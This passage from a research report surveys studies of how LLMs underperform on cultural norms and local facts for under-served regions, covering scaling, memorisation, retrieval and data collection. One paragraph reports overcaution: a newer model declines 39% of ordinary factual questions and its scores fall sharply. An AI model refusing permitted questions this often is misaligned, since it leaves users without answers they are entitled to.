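More recent models still predict norms less accurately for Africa than for the West. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used ratings from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. Participants rated 15 kinds of behaviour, such as arguing, singing or kissing, in ten situations on a scale from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). Four models then predicted the average rating in each society. Like the survey predictions of Ziems and colleagues, this task tests knowledge rather than default opinions. The ratings measure how acceptable people find a behaviour, whereas the *CultureForest* questions ask which response respects a norm.

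The researchers correlated predictions with ratings over the 150 scenarios within each society. The correlation averaged 0.89 in the West and 0.78 in Africa for GPT-5, and 0.86 and 0.76 for GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar gaps of 0.10 and 0.12. None of these comparisons shows the effect of model size. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 are successive models of undisclosed size, and they also ran differently in this test, since GPT-5 reasoned before every answer and GPT-5.4 never did.

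Whether the gap changed from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 depends on the measure:

| Measure | GPT-5: West, Africa | GPT-5.4: West, Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation within a society | 0.89, 0.78 | 0.86, 0.76 |
| Average error, in scale points | 0.81, 0.99 | 0.93, 0.94 |
| Average error, ignoring overall strictness | 0.70, 0.97 | 0.66, 0.81 |
| Share of a society's distinctiveness recovered | 25%, 25% | 18%, 18% |

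The gap in average error almost disappeared, mainly because GPT-5.4 did worse in the West. Its predicted ratings were on average 0.64 points too low, twice GPT-5's bias.

The third row removes this general bias. The error then falls for both regions, and by more for Africa. There is a simpler explanation for Africa's larger fall than better knowledge of African norms. All four models exaggerate the contrast between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, but GPT-5.4 does so less than GPT-5. Ratings in less developed societies tend to lie closer together, so the error falls more for these societies when a model exaggerates the contrast less. The correlation within a society, which does not depend on how widely the predictions are spread, fell slightly for both regions.

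The last row measures how well the models capture what makes each society different. For every scenario, Eriksson and colleagues subtracted the average over all societies and examined how much of the remaining difference the model reproduced. A model that fully captured the differences would score 100%. Both models did equally badly for the West and Africa, and somewhat better for Asia, where GPT-5 scored 38% and GPT-5.4 scored 27%. High correlations within a society therefore come mostly from norms that people share almost everywhere. For example, a model needs no information about Ghana to predict that people there find shouting in a library less acceptable than reading in one.

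Africa's lower correlation may reflect norms further from the world average, or ratings closer together, more than a lack of specific knowledge. Models made smaller errors for more developed societies, but most of this advantage disappeared after the researchers controlled for distance from the world average and the spread of ratings. For GPT-5, the standardised relationship between development and error shrank from −0.75 to −0.14. However, development and the spread of ratings are strongly correlated (0.71), so the analysis cannot fully separate their effects. The raters were also not typical of their countries, since on average 70% of each sample were students.

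All four models also predicted differences between societies that were less than half as large as the measured ones. For a typical scenario, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings across societies was only 0.23 to 0.33. GPT-5 did much better on kissing (0.62) than on talking (0.07), perhaps because people write more about cultural differences in behaviour that some consider vulgar. Asking in the local language helped modestly, but even then no model recovered the measured differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where participants had answered the same Arabic questionnaire.

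When Eriksson and colleagues questioned four models without naming a society, three gave answers closest to their own predictions for the United States. The answers of the fourth, Claude Opus 4.6, were closest to its predictions for Australia, followed by the United States. The models' answers were not especially close to Americans' actual ratings, so default answers that resemble a model's predictions for the United States can still misrepresent Americans.

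## Can scale alone make up for missing data?

In most experiments so far, regional gaps persist in larger models. But models keep growing, and there are good reasons to think the gaps might still close. Larger models retain facts that smaller ones lose, so they could eventually learn the customs of places that few people write about. They are also better at applying what they learned in one language to another. In four of the five model families in *INCLUDE-2.0*, larger models lost less accuracy when a question was in its original language instead of English. Larger models also have more room to improve on under-served regions. A model that correctly answers 95% of questions about France and 40% of questions about Ghana can gain at most 5 points on France, but up to 60 on Ghana.

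Scale alone may not make up for missing data. A model can't recall a local rule that nobody wrote down, though it can sometimes guess one from general principles. Training also rewards a model for predicting whatever appears most often, so it learns common facts first. Filters can remove much of the material from under-served places, as in the image experiments, and the later training that turns a model into an assistant may favour some groups over others. A larger model trained on the same uneven data might therefore learn more about every region but still perform worse on the same ones.

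Both views accept that larger models learn more rare facts. The open question is whether rare facts catch up with common ones.

### Counting the documents behind a fact

Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) point out in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that most knowledge on the web appears infrequently. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) did an early study of how this affects models, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For each of thousands of trivia questions, they counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject and the answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The counts are rough, since only about 60% of the documents in a sample helped to answer the question.

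BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when its training data contained around ten relevant documents and more than 55% when it contained around 10,000. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, it was over four times as accurate as the 560-million-parameter version.

People given the background text did best on the rare questions, which suggests that those questions aren't simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also tested the effect of the documents directly. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model, deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions, and trained the model again. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion, but hardly changed on those that had few, because the first model had already got most of them wrong.

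On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose in a straight line with the logarithm of model size. Extending the line, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters, almost six million times as many as BLOOM, to match human accuracy. (The paper's introduction gives 10^15.) Neither figure is a good forecast, because both are based on changing only the model's size. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, the newer generation of Gemma was more accurate on local facts than the older one at almost the same size.

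### A formula for size and frequency

A more recent study, *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026), combines both factors in one formula. The researchers asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million works in a research catalogue, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. Software checked whether the references existed and had the right details, and another model judged their relevance. One of the researchers co-founded the company that makes the checking software, but the other four validated it. Small models often invented references. In political science, eight of the nine references from a one-billion-parameter Llama model were the same book with different years.

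For 16 dense models from four families, the researchers fitted

log-odds of the score = 1.48 · log₁₀ P + 0.46 · log₁₀ S − 5.19

where the score runs from 0 to 1, P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of works on the topic. The formula gives these scores for the two topics:

| Parameters | 10 billion | 100 billion | 1 trillion | 10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
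| Rural school dropout | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Gap | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Difference in log-odds | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

As models get larger, the gap widens and then narrows, as in the invented example at the start of this report. A large enough model does well on both topics, but its shortfall from a perfect score is almost seven times as large on rural dropout as on climate change. For the smallest model in the table, the shortfall is 1.3 times as large.

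The formula assumes that the difference in log-odds between common and rare topics stays constant as models grow. It has no term that would let size help rare topics more than common ones, so it cannot be used to test whether rare topics catch up. The assumption is consistent with the Llama results in *INCLUDE-2.0*, where the difference in log-odds between widely documented and local facts barely changed with size.

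Results from the largest model in the study tentatively suggest that scale can help. In most models, topics with more literature got better scores, with a median rank correlation of 0.55. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, the correlation across all 24 topics was only 0.02, although Smith and colleagues emphasise that it scored 0.90 on climate change and only 0.43 on rural dropout. They attribute the low correlation to a ceiling effect, since the model's average score was 0.85. With one model and ten references per topic, it is hard to tell a ceiling effect from real catching up on topics with less literature.

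Larger models also recalled less-cited papers. The median paper that Llama 3.1-8B recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. But Smith and colleagues estimate that, through size alone, a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural dropout, one of the rarest topics. Their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. These estimates are 20 to 30 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro. All the references were in English, and the study did not compare regions.

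### Why common facts come first

Memorization is hard to study with real facts because a model can guess some of them. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) avoided this problem by training small models on 100,000 random strings, each made of 100 zeros and ones. The second most common string appeared half as often as the first, the third appeared a third as often as the first, and so on.

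The number of strings a model could memorise grew in proportion to its size, with models storing roughly half a bit to one bit per parameter. Models memorised the strings approximately in order of frequency, starting with the most common, so larger models had room for rarer ones. This supports the case for scale, as does the finding that larger models needed fewer repetitions to memorise a string.

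The models also got better at memorising as they learned more strings. In the 12-layer models, a string that appeared a tenth as often as another needed only about a fifth as many repetitions, because the model had already learned many others by then. Those repetitions were further apart, though, so the model still took about twice as long to learn the rarer string. When the researchers replaced all the strings with new ones halfway through training, the models learned the new set faster than the first. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorised some new strings after seeing them once.

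Facts differ from random strings because people state the same fact in many ways, and a model can use one fact to infer another. If the pattern for random strings still carries over to facts, increasing a model's size could help it recall a custom mentioned five times in its data as reliably as one mentioned fifty times, but it would not help with a custom that is never mentioned.

The experiment also shows a risk of adding new material later, because the models had forgotten the original strings by the end of training. *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (2026) gives this kind of forgetting as a reason further pretraining on cultural texts does not close the gap.

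### Facts that never reach the data

Collecting more web text of the usual kind may add few new facts. Kandpal and colleagues compared five large, mostly English text collections and found that they covered the same facts well and the same facts badly, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between their document counts. *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* (Diaz and Madaio, 2024) lists communities that web collections may miss altogether, such as people who rely on radio, people with low literacy, and people who use phones but don't write web pages.

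Knowledge can be available in a local language but not in English. For the benchmark *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) had native speakers write 1,064 questions in 11 languages from local sources. Each question had a single short, verifiable answer. The researchers found direct evidence in English for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions. A model trained only on English text would therefore have little relevant knowledge to transfer to the other languages.

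The 21 models Chen and colleagues tested all had large score differences between languages. The score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share correct among those the model attempted. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best overall, scoring from 52.8 in Japanese to 79.7 in French. The researchers attribute the differences to how much text from each culture the models were trained on, but they did not measure any model's training data. Japanese was the lowest-scoring language for 18 of the 21 models, although it has plenty of text online. The researchers say the Japanese questions were harder and the Thai ones easier, so the ranking of languages is poor evidence of how much training text each culture had.

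How often a model declines to answer also affects its score. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43.9 in Chinese and 51.0 in Thai, while its successor, Opus 4.7, scored 11.3 and 16.9. The newer model probably didn't lose that much knowledge, since it declined to answer 39% of all questions, compared with 18% for the older one, and was right more often when it did answer.

A small comparison on the 84 French questions offers more direct evidence that training data matters. CroissantLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model focused on French, answered 11 correctly, while Qwen3-1.7B, a general multilingual model of the same size, answered 3. The difference is only eight questions, and the two models differ in more than their data.

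### Whose idea of a good answer?

Diaz and Madaio have a deeper objection, which would apply even if the training data covered everyone. They direct it mainly at claims about dataset size. What matters is how good a model is for the people who use it, and the score that a scaling law predicts is only a stand-in for that. Their argument then has four steps:

1. A score reflects the people whose data went into the evaluation.
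2. As datasets and user populations grow, they include more communities.
3. Communities can want different things from a model. For example, measures of fairness that come from American law overlook caste, which matters greatly in India.
4. The more communities there are, the more likely it is that a single score conflicts with what some of them value. Optimising for that score could then make the model worse for them.

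Suppose a chatbot advises people on how to decline invitations. Ninety of 100 users want frank wording, and the other ten find it rude. If a new version is franker, approval might rise from 60% to 90% among the ninety and fall from 60% to 40% among the ten. Average approval would rise from 60% to 85%, so the new version would look better even though it serves the smaller group worse.

The best reply is that many regional questions have agreed answers. People in a country usually agree on its speed limit or the name of a festival, even if they may disagree about good manners. If a model gets such factual questions wrong more often for Ethiopia than for the United States, nearly everyone would call that a failure, and fixing it doesn't have to make the model worse for anyone else. *MSQA* and much of *INCLUDE-2.0* consist of these questions.

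This reply is incomplete because someone still has to choose which facts to test and decide whether declining to answer is better than a wrong guess, as the two Claude models show. Chen and colleagues themselves describe factual knowledge as necessary but not sufficient for serving a culture well.

The fourth step is the least secure because Diaz and Madaio did not test whether quality falls for particular communities, by those communities' own standards, as models or datasets grow. They do cite cases in which larger models or datasets did worse on some measure, such as toxic language. They compare the problem to the curse of multilinguality, which Chuang and colleagues' larger image model largely escaped. Diaz and Madaio anticipate this kind of reply and point out that remedies for multilingual models depend on a known list of languages and a measure for each, and that no such list exists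 for communities and their values.

A model also doesn't always have to compromise between conflicting values. If it knows where a user lives, it can give different advice in Kabul and Toronto, and Arif and colleagues found that naming the country removed much of the gap in advice. The argument is therefore more convincing as a criticism of single scores and default answers than as a reason to expect larger models to fail.

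### Uneven protection in larger models

One study seems to show a larger model favouring some groups. *Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refused to produce hateful content about 16 groups, defined by ethnicity, nationality, religion, gender, sexuality, disability or age. The English part covers 13 of them, with about 2,000 requests for each. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures, and the log-odds are approximate.

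| Model | Average refusal rate | Standard deviation across groups (points) | Relative to average | Standard deviation in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2% | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16% | 6.2 | 0.39 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 24% | about 9.5 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 36% | 5.9 | 0.16 | 0.3 |

From the smaller Qwen model to the larger one, the spread across groups grew fifteenfold in points. Much of that growth is a floor effect, as Brito and colleagues acknowledge, but the spread also roughly doubled relative to the average and in log-odds, so the low starting level does not explain all of it. Sampling noise does not explain the growth either. With 2,000 requests per group, chance alone would produce a spread of about 0.3 points in the smaller model, which suggests that its true spread was even smaller than the measured 0.4.

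The small model is still an unreliable baseline. The automated judges classified about one answer in ten differently from human reviewers. When true refusals are this rare, many of the recorded refusals could be misclassifications, which would hide real differences between groups.

Qwen3-32B refused 31% of requests targeting Black people, but only 7% of those targeting people with mental disabilities and 8% of those targeting people with physical disabilities. Every group had started near 2%, so protection for people with disabilities did rise, although Brito and colleagues describe it as stagnating. It rose much less than protection for Black people.

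Size alone doesn't determine how well a model protects different groups. Llama 3.2-1B, with about one thirtieth of the parameters of Qwen3-32B, refused harmful requests more often and more evenly across groups. The researchers then trained the smaller model further on examples of good and bad responses, none of them about Native Americans. Its refusal rate for that group still rose from 32% to 73%. Later training can therefore extend protection to groups missing from the training examples, even in a small model. The researchers did not check whether the retrained model also refused harmless requests. The groups in the study are also not the same as regions, although models tended to protect Mexican people better than Chinese people.

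### Looking facts up

If a model doesn't remember a fact, it may be able to look it up. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds relevant texts and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. This can remove the disadvantage of rare facts almost entirely. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia paragraph that contained the answer, accuracy was higher on questions about rare facts than on questions about common ones. With three paragraphs from an ordinary search, accuracy improved for facts of every frequency, and most for rare ones. But Wikipedia contained the answers to these questions, and it doesn't contain all local knowledge.

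Retrieval has done less for cultural questions. On *MSQA*, web search raised the scores of GPT-5.2 and Doubao-2.0-lite by 4 to 5 points and did not help DeepSeek-V3.2. Chen and colleagues attribute the limited gains to poor indexing of local sources and to models not always using what the search finds. In a separate check, translating the questions into English helped about as much as retrieval, and combining the two added nothing. *CORAL* (2026) similarly argues that rewriting or translating a query cannot help if the local evidence is absent or buried under sources from elsewhere.

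The choice of sources matters. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Processing in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models answered questions about the Hakka people of Taiwan much better when they could consult sources that included texts by the community.

Retrieval can even create a gap between countries. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 models to write about 155 topics, many of them historical events and public figures from 12 countries. They measured how many different claims the answers contained, giving less weight to claims that rarely appeared. Without retrieval, the variety was similar for most countries. Retrieval increased variety overall, but more for the United States, India, Russia, France and China than for the others. Countries gained more when the search results about them were more varied (correlation of 0.73). The researchers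 ran the search from the United States.

The same study found that larger models made a narrower range of claims than smaller ones. This is not necessarily bad, because some of the claims that disappeared may have been false. But the answers, which were in English, matched English Wikipedia more closely than local-language Wikipedia for five of eight countries, and the reverse was true for none. Even a model that is accurate about a country can mostly repeat what English speakers write about it.

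### Collecting what is missing

Changing the training data has produced some of the largest measured reductions in gaps. Retraining an image model's last layer on household photographs cut its regional gap by about two thirds, and giving seven languages a larger share of the data narrowed the language gap more than using a larger model did. Both experiments used existing material. *Injecting Knowledge from Social Science Journals to Improve Indonesian Cultural Understanding* (2026) proposes another existing source that is easy to overlook, Indonesian social science journals.

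Other knowledge has to come from people. *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models* (Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of dishes, clothes, festivals and other cultural items from 29 countries. The researchers took items from Wikidata, a public database, then had a language model suggest more. Local reviewers checked the suggestions with the least search traffic, and each one stayed in if at least one of three reviewers recognised it as part of the culture. Landmarks and historical events made up about 90% of the collection, while food and clothing were scarce.

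Stepanyan and colleagues therefore asked people in nine countries, including Ghana, Indonesia and Brazil, to contribute items. This added about 200 items on each of three topics that the database and the model had both missed. Local contributors can also decide what is worth recording, which partly answers Diaz and Madaio's concern about who sets the standard. But the researchers used the collection to examine existing models, not to train new ones, so its effect on regional gaps is unknown.

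Adding data may help a larger model more than a smaller one. Smith and colleagues' formula predicts that increasing the literature on a topic from 32 works to 800 would raise the score from 0.15 to 0.25 for a model with 70 billion parameters, and from 0.35 to 0.50 for one with 405 billion. The formula is based on a correlation, and nobody has tested the prediction by adding the works and retraining the models. In the image experiments, more Telugu data also helped the larger model more.
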